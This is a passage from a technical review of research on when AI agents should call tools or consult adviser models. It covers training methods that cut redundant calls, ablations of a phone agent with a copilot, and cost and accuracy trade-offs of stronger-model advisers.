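Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, trained Metis, an 8-billion-parameter Alibaba agent that answers questions about images. *Act Wisely* argues that such agents often call a tool when the image alone is enough to answer the question. The researchers trained accuracy and efficiency through separate channels, so that the model first learns to solve the task and then to rely less on tools. The project's headline reports a drop in tool calls from 98% to 2%.

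The headline figure measures only how often the agent calls tools. It doesn't show that all the calls it stopped making were redundant, which would require running each question with and without the tool. The abstract does report higher overall accuracy alongside the drop in calls.

Metis's results also depend on how heavily training weighs efficiency. Yan and colleagues report five scores, ranging from 54.1 to 91.1, with a weight of 0.15. Raising the weight to 0.20 lowered all five by 0.8 to 3.7 points.

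### Credit for each part of a run

When a run succeeds after three searches, training on the final answer alone can't easily tell which search helped. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, address this with CARL, which divides each run into segments. In one segment the model writes a call, in the next it extracts what it needs from the result, and in the last it answers. A second component, the critic, estimates the probability of a right final answer at each boundary. The credit for a segment is the change in that estimate:

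credit = *V*(after) − *V*(before)

The last segment's credit is the actual result (1 or 0) minus the critic's estimate before that segment. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.30, rises to 0.60 after a search, and falls to 0.40 because the model copies the wrong date. The model then recovers and answers correctly. The search gets +0.30, the copying −0.20 and the answer +0.60, which add up to 0.70, the difference between the result and the first estimate. If the estimate starts at 0.95, a needless search gets credit close to zero.

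CARL rewards only the final answer and does not penalize tool calls. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B made fewer calls when trained with CARL than when Kumar and colleagues trained it with Search-R1, a standard method that also rewards only the final answer.

| Test | Accuracy, Search-R1 → CARL | Calls per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.8% → 47.9% | 1.91 → 1.57 | 1,837 → 1,193 |
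| 2WikiMultihopQA | 41.7% → 48.3% | 1.84 → 1.21 | 1,775 → 1,139 |
| MuSiQue | 22.1% → 30.4% | 3.48 → 3.28 | 2,682 → 2,511 |

CARL cut tool calls mostly on questions that the original model could answer without tools at least once in five tries. On these, it called a tool 38.6% of the time, against 82.6% for Search-R1, and was more accurate (87.0% against 77.2%). On the rest, it called a tool 97.8% of the time. CARL saved few calls on MuSiQue because the original model could answer only about 7% of those questions without tools.

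Not all of this comes from the credit rule, because CARL also shortens the context by replacing each raw search result with the model's short extract. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit. Preparing the critic for the 7B model took about 420 GPU-hours, roughly as much as the main training run. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour and a cent per search, saving 0.34 searches per HotpotQA question would cover the cost of preparing the critic after about 310,000 questions, or sooner if token savings are counted.

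Improving the search results helped more than improving the model's decisions about searching. CARL's accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 30.4% to 45.0% when Kumar and colleagues replaced their basic keyword search with a commercial search service.

### Longer tasks and a collapse to zero calls

Most of these tests need only a few calls per question. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, where the models averaged 8 to 11 calls using web search, page retrieval, Python and a file reader. They retrained the models with their own version of OTC and with a new method, CARE-PO. The table gives success rates, with calls per task in brackets.

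| Model | Original model | OTC | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5% (8.3) | 28.1% (4.1) | 31.9% (5.0) | 31.9% (7.6) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2% (8.3) | 40.6% (5.0) | 39.8% (3.4) | 43.8% (4.4) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3% (10.7) | 52.1% (5.6) | 57.4% (5.2) | 54.7% (6.1) |

The OTC result for the 27B model comes from partway through training. After step 300, the model's tool calls fell to 0.01 per attempt. In OTC's GRPO version, the target for each question is the fewest calls in any correct attempt so far, so one lucky guess without a tool can set the target to zero. Attempts that search then receive a lower reward and become rarer, which gives the model less chance to learn that searching works better.

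CARE-PO estimates how many calls each question should take before training begins, so the target stays fixed as the model learns. It penalizes missing evidence, so a correct answer without any calls earns no more reward than one that used the full estimated number. The model learns a different penalty per call for low and high effort, and the user can switch between them with a tag in the prompt, without retraining.

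On GAIA, 58.5% of the calls saved came from having fewer runs reach the limit of 20 calls. The original 9B model hit that limit in 15.6% of its runs, and almost all of those ended in a wrong answer. At low effort, the share fell to 1.4%. A model acting as judge labelled 21% of the removed calls as necessary.

On shorter tasks, the 9B model lost accuracy by calling less often. At low effort, it called 23% as often as before on four sets of questions outside its training, and its accuracy fell on all four. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it dropped from 75.8% to 63.2%. The 4B and 27B models showed no significant loss at either setting.

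### Larger allowances and a running count

Limiting tool calls at run time requires no training. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp with separate budgets for searches and for opening web pages. One condition added a Budget Tracker, which inserts the amounts used and remaining into the context after every tool result. The last column shows the cost per question divided by accuracy.

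| Allowance per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| 10, with tracker | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

On its own, raising the agent's search limit from 10 to 100 improved accuracy by only 2.3 points, at a cost of about $2 per additional correct answer. With the limit at 100, the agent used about 14 searches because it stopped once it judged that it had an answer or was stuck.

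The tracker produced a similar gain at about 64 cents per additional right answer. At the same allowance, the agent searched slightly more with the tracker than without it and opened nearly twice as many pages. The tracker saved money only in comparison with an agent that had no tracker and needed an allowance of 100 calls to reach the same accuracy. With 100 calls allowed and the tracker on, accuracy rose further, to 14.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 also improved, by 1.0 and 1.8 points.

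The tracker begins with a short guide to using tools at different levels of remaining budget, so this advice may account for some of the gain. Stating a budget isn't enough for every model. When Ye and colleagues put a budget in the prompt for Qwen3.5-9B, without training, its success on GAIA fell from 40.2% to 35.4% and it made slightly more calls. The results may differ because the tracker keeps a running count, since the models in Wu and colleagues' price test also overspent most when they had to keep count themselves. They may also differ simply because some models are stronger than others.

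Training also reduces calls on tasks beyond search and arithmetic. *ToolSciVer* (2026) used OTC's efficiency term for an agent that checks scientific claims against documents and charts, and calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example while accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reports 18 to 25% fewer calls and higher scores, averaged over nine tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. But software can grade the answers to all these tasks. A research report or a change to a large program has no such simple score, so it is harder to verify that skipping a call did no harm.

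The largest model trained in these experiments has 70 billion parameters, and none is a current frontier model. GPT-5.5 searched on only 32% of questions in Wu and colleagues' test when it could choose whether to search, so such training could remove fewer calls from it than from a model that searches several times per question. A running count of remaining searches is easier to try on a frontier model, but Liu and colleagues measured its benefit on agents that failed more than 85% of BrowseComp questions. Agents that now answer 84 to 88% of those questions correctly may stop too early less often, or may mostly waste calls checking answers they already have, and the count could reduce one of these problems while worsening the other.

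## Ablations of a small copilot that calculates and recalls

In most of those training experiments, the tool was a search engine or a code interpreter. In *UI-Copilot*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that operates an Android phone and calls a 4-billion-parameter model, the copilot, as its tool. The copilot can act as a calculator or as a retriever over the agent's own notes.

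### How the agent and the copilot share the work

One test task is to look up Nvidia's share price in the Bing app, find the company's latest revenue growth in the AP News app, and calculate price × (1 + growth). By the time the agent has both figures, the price is several screens back. Many phone agents keep all their earlier reasoning in the context. Lu and colleagues argue that this overloads the model, which then misremembers figures, loses track of what it has done and makes arithmetic errors.

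UI-Copilot stores the agent's progress separately from its detailed reasoning. At each step, the agent sees a screenshot and names a tool (calculator, retriever or none). After any result comes back, it writes its reasoning, an action such as a tap or a swipe, and a short summary of progress. The action and summary stay in the context, while the reasoning, which includes what the agent read on the screen, goes into a text file. In the Nvidia task, the context might show that the agent has found the share price, with the price itself stored in the file.

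When the agent calls the retriever, the copilot receives the whole file, the task instruction and the summaries, and returns the facts it selects as useful. It reads all of this on every call, so a call late in a task costs more than an early one. It doesn't receive the old screenshots, so it can't recover a price that the agent never wrote down.

When the agent calls the calculator, the copilot writes a short Python program and an interpreter runs it. In Lu and colleagues' formula for this call, the copilot receives the instruction and the summaries but not the file, so it can use a number from an earlier screen only if the agent put it in a summary. In the Nvidia run, the agent retrieved the two figures, called the calculator and got the right answer, 306.89. The result depends on the smaller model's program, whereas with an ordinary calculator the agent would write the expression itself.

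### Separate training for tools and taps

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to find out how much that part contributes. Lu and colleagues ablated both the training and the tools.

They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, and a set of phone sessions recorded by people. GPT-4o added tool choices, reasoning and summaries to the recordings. After fine-tuning on these examples, the agent went through reinforcement learning on two separate sets of data:

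- **Tool choice:** The agent picked a tool for each of 600 questions. A valid format earned 0.1, and matching the expected tool earned another 0.9. The questions comprised 170 for the retriever, 80 for the calculator and 350 that needed neither.
- **Screen actions:** The agent worked through 2,000 recorded tasks without tools. It earned rewards for the right type of action and the right details, such as where to tap, and built up its history from its own summaries.

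The fully trained agent chose the expected tool on 95.0% of 1,000 test questions and completed 16.1% of 1,536 multi-step phone tasks. Without the tool-choice training, those figures were 83.6% and 16.5%. Without the action training, they were 94.4% and 10.0%. Each kind of training improved its target skill and had little effect on the other. The action training worked only when the agent used its own summaries. With summaries from the expert recordings, the agent completed 10.2% of the tasks.

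Training did not involve the copilot, so the agent never learned whether a call had helped. It learned to match GPT-4o's judgments about which questions need a tool, and those judgments are closer to a measure of need than of utility. GPT-4o also wrote the 1,000 test questions, with about the same mix of tool choices as the training set, so an agent that always chose "none" would score about 58%.

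### A memory test and a general one

Lu and colleagues tested the tools on two sets of phone tasks. One set, *AndroidWorld*, has 116 tasks in 20 real apps. Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) built it, and their best agent at the time completed 30.6% of the tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) explains that software checks success by inspecting the device's state. The software also fills in new names, phone numbers and dates, so the same task can differ between runs.

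*MemGUI-Bench* (2026) has 128 tasks. The benchmark's web page lists 115 of them as memory tasks, compared with only 6 in AndroidWorld. In one task, the agent has to note the names and points of the top three Formula 1 drivers, search for each driver's age, and write all of it into a note in a third app. Language models judge whether a run succeeded. By Lu and colleagues' count, 25 of the 115 memory tasks also centre on arithmetic. A MemGUI-Bench task takes 36.2 steps on average if the agent makes no mistakes, compared with 8.4 for AndroidWorld. A copilot that recalls and calculates should therefore help far more on MemGUI-Bench than on AndroidWorld.

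### Removing the tools

Lu and colleagues selected 55 tasks from MemGUI-Bench and 60 from AndroidWorld for the ablations. In this table, steps include tool calls. The last two rows are for a workflow that consults the copilot at every step.

| Version | MemGUI-Bench, solved of 55 | Steps | AndroidWorld, solved of 60 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning in context, no tools | 6 (10.9%) | 19.5 | 35 (58.3%) | 14.4 |
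| Summaries in context, no tools | 6 (10.9%) | 18.7 | 39 (65.0%) | 13.1 |
| Summaries and one tool | 11 (20.0%) | 19.4 | 40 (66.7%) | 13.4 |
| Summaries and the other tool | 12 (21.8%) | 20.1 | about 40 (67.3%) | 14.0 |
| Summaries and both tools | 20 (36.4%) | 19.3 | 40 (66.7%) | 13.8 |
| Copilot at every step, version A | 14 (25.5%) | 33.4 | 41 (68.3%) | 27.8 |
| Copilot at every step, version B | 12 (21.8%) | 35.2 | 32 (53.3%) | 25.0 |

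On the memory tasks, the two tools together raised the number of tasks solved from 6 to 20 and added only 0.6 steps per task. On AndroidWorld, they added 0.7 steps per task and raised the number solved by one, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

The gain on the memory tasks is unlikely to be due to luck. In the least favourable case, the 20 tasks solved with tools included none of the 6 solved without them, so adding tools gained 20 tasks and lost 6. If the tools made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The evidence for either tool alone is much weaker. One of them added five tasks, and even if it lost none, that result would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The two single-tool versions differ by one task, so neither tool looks more useful than the other.

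Separately, the tools added five and six tasks, and together they added fourteen, three more than the sum of the separate gains. That difference is too small to establish that the tools work better as a pair. The Nvidia task shows why they might, since the agent must both recall the price and multiply correctly to succeed.

The tools seem to do more than return information that the design had taken away. In the version with summaries and no tools, the agent's detailed observations go into a file that nothing reads. But an agent that kept all its reasoning in the context also solved only 6 of the 55 memory tasks (first row of the table), so having the figures in the context was not enough. Similarly, in Maekawa and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 lost track of values that were already in its context.

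### What the subsets leave out

The subsets seem to contain most of the tasks this agent can solve. On the full MemGUI-Bench, the agent with both tools solved 21 of 128 tasks at the first attempt, only one more than it solved in the 55-task subset. If the two runs were similar, it solved about one of the other 73 tasks. The tools would then have added about 11 or 12 points across the whole benchmark, compared with the 25 they added on the subset.

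For AndroidWorld, Lu and colleagues report full results with and without tools. Success rose from 32.2% to 39.1%, or about 37 tasks to 45. This gain is larger than the one on the subset, but still uncertain, because the totals don't show how many tasks the tools fixed and how many they broke. If they fixed eight and broke none, luck would be an unlikely explanation. If they fixed 15 and broke 7, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

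Results also appear to vary between runs, so differences of one or two tasks in the ablation table mean very little. Without tools, the agent solved 39 tasks in the 60-task subset but only about 37 in the full test, which contains the subset. Either the agent did worse on some of the same tasks in the full test or the setup changed. On the full MemGUI-Bench, allowing three attempts instead of one raised the number of tasks solved from 21 to 26, so at least five tasks had different outcomes on different attempts.

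Small subsets are fairly common in this field because each run takes many steps on a phone. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026), a later system tested on the same benchmark, uses 40 tasks for its ablations and allows up to three attempts at each. Each task is therefore worth 2.5 points.

The paper's abstract gives a larger improvement for AndroidWorld, 17.1 points over the original Qwen model, but most of that comes from training. The original model scored 22.0% and the trained agent scored 32.2% without tools, so training added 10.2 points and the copilot added the other 6.9.

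### Calling on demand or at every step

The agent called a tool on about 13% of steps in the MemGUI-Bench subset and about 6% in the AndroidWorld subset. At 19.3 and 13.8 steps per task, that is about 2.5 calls per memory task and 0.8 per AndroidWorld task. By this estimate, the agent made about 140 calls across the 55 memory tasks to solve 14 more of them, or ten calls per additional success. On AndroidWorld it made about 50 calls for one more success.

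The agent also took fewer screen actions on the memory tasks when it had the tools, about 17 instead of 19, assuming every call counts as a step. A fact from the notes can save the agent from reopening an app to look it up. But the averages include failed runs, and an agent that gives up early also takes few steps.

The every-step workflow, which used the same agent and copilot, took between 25 and 35 steps per task. Steps include calls to the copilot, so about half of them were probably calls. That leaves about 17 screen actions per memory task, about as many as the on-demand agent made. The main difference is that the on-demand agent made fewer calls to the copilot, about 2.5 per memory task instead of 17.

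The on-demand agent with both tools also solved more memory tasks than either version of the workflow, 20 against 14 and 12. However, each version seems to have had only one of the tools. Agents that could call a single tool on demand solved 11 and 12, so with equal tools the workflow did about as well or slightly better. On AndroidWorld, the better version of the workflow solved 41 tasks and the on-demand agent solved 40. These figures suggest that calling on demand saves calls, but they don't show that it makes the agent more accurate.

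Lu and colleagues measured this saving only in steps, so the saving in money or waiting time could be larger or smaller.

During training, the model called tools less often as its accuracy rose, even though the reward did not penalize calls. The right answer to more than half of the tool-choice questions was "none", so a model that began by calling too often would have learned to call less. Lu and colleagues found that the agent called the retriever more often than the calculator on every test, and called tools more often on the harder tests.

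### The copilot has to be good enough

Lu and colleagues then changed the copilot model but kept the agent and both tools the same. The last column is the average of the two subsets, weighted equally.

| Copilot | MemGUI-Bench, solved of 55 | AndroidWorld, solved of 60 | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 39 | 38.0% |
| The agent itself (7B) | 13 | 31 | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 17 | 32 | 42.1% |
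| Qwen3-0.6B | 15 | 38 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 | 37 | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 40 | 51.6% |

When the agent served as its own copilot, its average was 37.7%, slightly lower than with no copilot. It solved 13 memory tasks, up from 6, but only 31 AndroidWorld tasks, down from 39. This fits the earlier formula for repaired and spoiled answers, since the agent alone fails most of the memory tasks and solves most of the AndroidWorld ones.

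With every copilot except the 4B model, the agent completed fewer AndroidWorld tasks than it did without tools, although the difference was only one or two tasks for the two smallest models. These weak copilots are a little like the dummy calculator in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because the agent follows the same calling procedure but gets less useful results. Unlike the dummy, they can return a wrong fact that the agent then types into a form.

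Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since a 0.6B text model was a better copilot on AndroidWorld than either version of the 7B model that also reads images. Lu and colleagues attribute the 4B model's performance to its ability to understand and summarise a context. The trained agent may have been especially unsuited to the job because it was trained to produce screen actions in a fixed format, whereas the copilot has to write a summary or a program. Among the three Qwen3 text models, the largest did best on both tests, but the differences were only three to five tasks on MemGUI-Bench and two or three on AndroidWorld. Lu and colleagues tested no text model larger than 4B.

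A good copilot also helps little when the agent uses it poorly. On the full MemGUI-Bench, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved only 5 of 128 tasks with the tools, compared with 21 for the trained agent. The trained agent also kept its history in a different form, so the gap doesn't measure skill with tools alone. But Lu and colleagues report that this agent made fewer mistakes in choosing and carrying out calls.

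### Failures that neither tool can fix

GPT-4o sorted the errors of both agents into types. When both agents had tools, the most common failure on both tests was losing track of progress, for example by repeating actions, doing parts of the task in the wrong order or stopping early. Training and summaries together nearly halved these failures. Memory and arithmetic errors also fell.

Three failed runs show errors that remain with the copilot. In a maze task, the agent kept pressing "down" although a black barrier blocked the way. In a task about comparing used cars, it tried to change the app's country setting, which was irrelevant. In the third, it had to copy reimbursable expenses from a text file into another app. It wrote in its reasoning that it still had transactions to review, but its next action ended the task. The copilot reads only text, so it can't point out the barrier, and no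 calculation or saved fact would have stopped the agent from ending the expense task early.

### Larger systems on the full benchmark

UI-Copilot scores high for its size but low in absolute terms. The table breaks down the tasks that five systems solved at the first attempt on the full MemGUI-Bench by the number of apps each task involves. GUI-Owl-7B is another phone agent, about the same size as UI-Copilot. M3A and Agent S2, the desktop agent mentioned earlier, are workflows that plan with Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

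| System | One app (28 tasks) | Two apps (56) | Three apps (34) | Four apps (10) | All (128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the copilot's tools | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 (3.9%) |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 (6.2%) |
| UI-Copilot-7B | 12 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 21 (16.4%) |
| Agent S2 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 35 (27.3%) |
| M3A | 13 | 16 | 10 | 3 | 42 (32.8%) |

UI-Copilot nearly matched the two larger systems on tasks within one app. On the 100 tasks that involve several apps, it solved 9, compared with 21 for Agent S2 and 29 for M3A. These tasks require an agent to carry facts from one app to another, so a retriever over the agent's notes makes up for only part of the difference between a 7B agent and a much larger planner.

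A large planner doesn't guarantee a good result either. Four other workflows with Gemini 2.5 Pro solved between 2.3% and 5.5% of the tasks on the first attempt, well below the 7B agent with its 4B copilot. The ablations cover only the 7B agent, so they don't show how much the same two tools would help a model that can already retain a price across several apps.

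## Trials of a stronger model as adviser

UI-Copilot's helper was smaller than the agent that called it. Developers also use the opposite arrangement, in which a cheap model runs the task and asks a stronger, more expensive model for guidance. The stronger model only reads the record of the run so far and writes a short plan or correction. Developers want most of its judgement without paying its rates for every token.

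### Anthropic's advisor tool

Anthropic released a ready-made version in April 2026. An agent calls the advisor tool as it would call a search engine, but passes no arguments, so it can't get worse advice by wording a question badly. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the company's servers send the adviser the full transcript, including the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, every earlier call and result, and whatever the agent has written in its current turn.

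The adviser has no tools, so it can't open a file or run a test and depends on what the agent has already collected. Its advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens long, but thinking brings its total output to between 1,400 and 1,800 tokens. The developer pays for all of it at the adviser's rate, although only the advice reaches the agent.

Developers can limit how many times the agent consults the adviser in one turn. Calls beyond the limit return an error, and the agent continues without further advice. Developers can also limit the length of each reply. On a set of hard reasoning problems, the adviser wrote about 4,200 to 5,900 tokens per call with no limit and 630 to 840 with a limit of 2,048. Anthropic found no loss of accuracy, but it ran only 40 problems per setting, too few to detect a small loss.

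### What Anthropic measured

In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as adviser scored 2.7 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. The benchmark consists of 300 software problems in nine programming languages. BestHub's *Can Opus + Sonnet Advisor Cut Costs While Raising AI Benchmark Scores?* gives the scores as 74.8% with the adviser and 72.1% without, and the cost of Sonnet alone as $1.09 per task.

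In this comparison, Sonnet alone ran with thinking turned on, while the advised Sonnet ran with thinking turned off and with extra instructions for coding. Some of the saving may therefore come from Sonnet writing fewer thinking tokens. A third run, with thinking off and no adviser, would separate the effect of turning thinking off from the effect of the adviser.

The baseline for Haiku 4.5 is easier to interpret because every run had thinking turned off. On BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as adviser, a difference far too large to be chance. The adviser couldn't search, so it must have helped by directing Haiku's searches, judging its results or recalling facts that Haiku didn't know. The pair cost more than Haiku alone, but Anthropic doesn't say how much more. If the pair cost less than about 2.1 times as much, the cost per correct answer fell.

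Anthropic also reports that Haiku with its adviser scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone and cost 85% less per task. The difference in scores implies that Sonnet scored about 58%. By these figures, a right answer from the pair cost about a fifth as much as one from Sonnet.

Anthropic sells all these models and ran the tests itself. Lehrburger (2026), an Anthropic employee, later published a less favourable result with newer models in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*. Agents had to approve, deny or escalate each of ten invented insurance claims, and each setup ran twice.

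| Agent | Right decisions in two runs | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 7 and 4 of 10 | $0.019 |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5 as adviser | 9 and 7 | $0.111 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, alone | 9 and 8 | $0.050 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with Opus 5 as adviser | 8 and 8 | $0.063 |
| Sonnet 5, medium effort, alone | 10 and 10 | $0.050 |

The adviser improved Haiku's results but multiplied its cost by nearly six. Sonnet at medium effort did better than either agent-adviser pair and cost less than half as much as Haiku with its adviser. Ten claims are too few to settle much, but every developer should make this comparison, because the alternative to an adviser is often a slightly better agent.

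### How many turns the advice must save

An extra model can lower the total bill if it stops the agent from wasting turns. Each turn resends the whole transcript, so twenty turns on a wrong approach cost far more than the few hundred tokens of advice that could have prevented them. But the adviser also has to read the transcript, at a higher price per token.

Lehrburger lists Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Opus 5 at $5 and $25. Suppose Sonnet calls Opus for advice when the transcript is 30,000 tokens long. Opus's input costs $0.15 and its 1,600-token reply costs $0.04, so the consultation costs $0.19, about four-fifths of it for input.

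If each Sonnet turn adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, including 500 output tokens, a turn at this transcript length costs about $0.065 without caching and $0.016 with it. The advice must save three turns without caching, or 13 with it, to cover its cost. The table repeats the calculation for other transcript lengths, assuming the transcript is as long during the saved turns as when Sonnet calls the adviser.

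| Transcript when the agent asks | Cost of the advice | Turns to save, no caching | Turns to save, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | $0.09 | 4 | 8 |
| 30,000 tokens | $0.19 | 3 | 13 |
| 100,000 tokens | $0.54 | 3 | 19 |

Caching lowers the cost of each wasted turn, so advice has to prevent more of them to pay for itself. Early advice costs less than late advice because the adviser has less text to process. The adviser's transcript can also be cached, but Anthropic estimates that this saves money only when a conversation includes about three or more consultations.

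Advice can also be worth buying when it saves no turns at all, if it makes success more likely. With *m* turns saved at a cost of *t* each, the earlier decision rule becomes

*V*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + *mt* > *c*

If a finished task is worth $5, advice that costs $0.19 and saves no turns has to raise the success rate by 3.8 percentage points to break even. If the advice saves five cached turns, 2.2 points are enough.

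### An independent test with Gemini models

In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested the same arrangement with Google's models, using Gemini 3 Flash at low effort as the agent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort as the adviser. The agent could get advice at most four times per task. For each way of deciding when to consult the adviser, the table gives the success rate, averaged over three runs, and the cost of the whole test set.

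| When the agent gets advice | Fixing software bugs (50 tasks) | Command-line tasks (50) | Customer service (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Once, at the start | 24.0%, $10.90 | 24.0%, $11.34 | 70.0%, $5.69 |
| When the agent system chooses | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| At random moments | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
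| At every opportunity | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| By rules based on Anthropic's advice | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| By learned timing | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Stronger model does the whole task | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

Advice usually raised both accuracy and cost. The only setup that cost less than the agent alone was a single plan at the start of each bug-fixing task, which lowered cost by 5% and raised success by 6 points. The work it saved would have cost more than the advice. The same early plan raised costs on the other two test sets.

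With learned timing, the cost per solved task fell by 28% for software bugs but rose by 57% for command-line tasks and 19% for customer service. No advised agent matched the stronger model working alone. The best one came closest in customer service, at about a third of the price.

The learned timing comes from a small controller called ARIA, which decides whether to consult the stronger model at moments such as before a step, when progress stalls or just before the agent submits its work. ARIA looks up the situation in a 24-entry table, based on how far the run has got, whether the latest output contains an error and whether the agent has already had advice. Sowietzki and colleagues filled in the table by running the agent on separate training tasks, where each solved task added 1 to the score and each consultation subtracted a small penalty.

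On software bugs, random timing, the Anthropic-style rules and learned timing all led to 2.5 to 2.8 consultations per task, but success ranged from 28% to 48%, so timing mattered a good deal. However, the agent solved only about three fewer tasks with the rules than with the learned controller, and the two tied on command-line tasks. A developer without graded training tasks would lose little by starting with the rules.

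The agent system consulted the stronger model only 0.41 times per software task when it decided for itself when to do so. About 77% of those consultations came in the last third of the run, compared with 47% for learned timing.

An agent can also receive good advice and not act on it. With learned timing, a language model labelled ignored advice as the main cause of 58% of the remaining failures on software bugs, and the researchers checked some of its labels by hand. *Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026) found similar behaviour in a system where specialist models review the main agent's plan. The reviewers proposed a different next step in 12 rounds. The agent kept its own plan in ten and followed part of the advice in two. In one of those two, a database lookup had failed with an unhelpful error. The reviewer suggested printing the raw reply, which revealed the mistake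 in the query, and the agent had the protein sequences it needed within two calls.

### Small advisers with special training

An adviser can be weaker than the agent if it has information the agent lacks. In the Berkeley paper *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to advise large commercial models that only their developers can retrain. The small model writes advice, the large model answers with that advice in its context, and the answer's score is the small model's reward in reinforcement learning.

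In one test, a large model works out the tax a person owes from their finances and the filing instructions, then revises its answer after the adviser comments. With the adviser, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.6%, even though the researchers had trained the adviser with the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini. The test has only 25 questions, all from the easiest level, so the gain is between four and five questions.

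On software tasks, the adviser learned to reduce the number of steps. When it gave Gemini 3 Pro new advice every five steps, the average run fell 17%, from 31.7 steps to 26.3, with no loss of success. The paper's abstract reports a 24.6% reduction for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fell from 19.1 steps to 14.4. The step counts also exclude the cost of running the adviser.

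The training was essential, because an untrained adviser of the same kind lowered GPT-4.1 mini's tax accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. On software tasks, an untrained adviser cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's steps even further, to 13.7, but the success rate fell from 61.2% to 52.6%.

Training an adviser also can't help where the adviser has nothing to add. A trained adviser made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini on a set of mathematics problems. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written text, a trained adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8. GPT-5 started higher and gained less, rising from 46.2 to 47.8.

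Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter adviser for a financial research agent made by Samaya, Koyluoglu's employer. The adviser reads each question before the agent starts and writes instructions specific to it, such as to distinguish a figure a company doesn't publish from a figure of zero. The agent's score on 220 expert questions rose from 52.9% to 56.6%. Running the agent at high effort without the adviser gave 56.0%, and the advised agent cost 37% less. Because the adviser runs only once, at the start, nobody has to decide when to call it, but it can't respond to anything the agent discovers along the way.

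### When intervention disrupts a good run

Advice from a stronger model during a run can rescue a run that is failing, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. It can do net harm even when the adviser raises few false alarms, if most runs succeed without help and failures are hard to repair. Suppose that 80 of 100 runs would succeed without advice, and that the adviser flags 18 of the 20 failing runs and 8 of the good ones. If its advice rescues a quarter of the failing runs it flags and ruins 60% of the good ones it flags, it rescues 4.5 runs and ruins 4.8.

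In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) report that their critic predicted failure very well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but its interventions lowered one model's success rate by 26 points and hardly changed another's. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks that agents often failed, intervention raised the success rate by 2.8 points. They recommend a 50-task pilot before deployment to find out how many runs an intervention rescues and how many it disrupts.

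Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured both effects at every step. They took 1,864 recorded runs by two open-weight agents, returned to each step, inserted a message and let the agent continue to the end. The four kinds of message were an instruction to reflect on progress, a critic's correction, a next action chosen by a stronger model, and advice based on a list of common past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

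On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, all four kinds of message sent at a random step lowered the scores of successful runs. The average loss reached 0.14 for the Gemma agent and 0.32 for the Qwen agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this loss is regression to the mean, so Li and colleagues also made their main comparison with the effect of rerunning subtracted, and most of its conclusions held.

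The researchers tested 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty, such as how probable its chosen tokens were. Together, these identified failing runs moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the measures that best detected failing runs differed from those that best located the steps where help worked. In runs that could still be saved, the first clear error usually came in the last third, while help was most useful in the middle.

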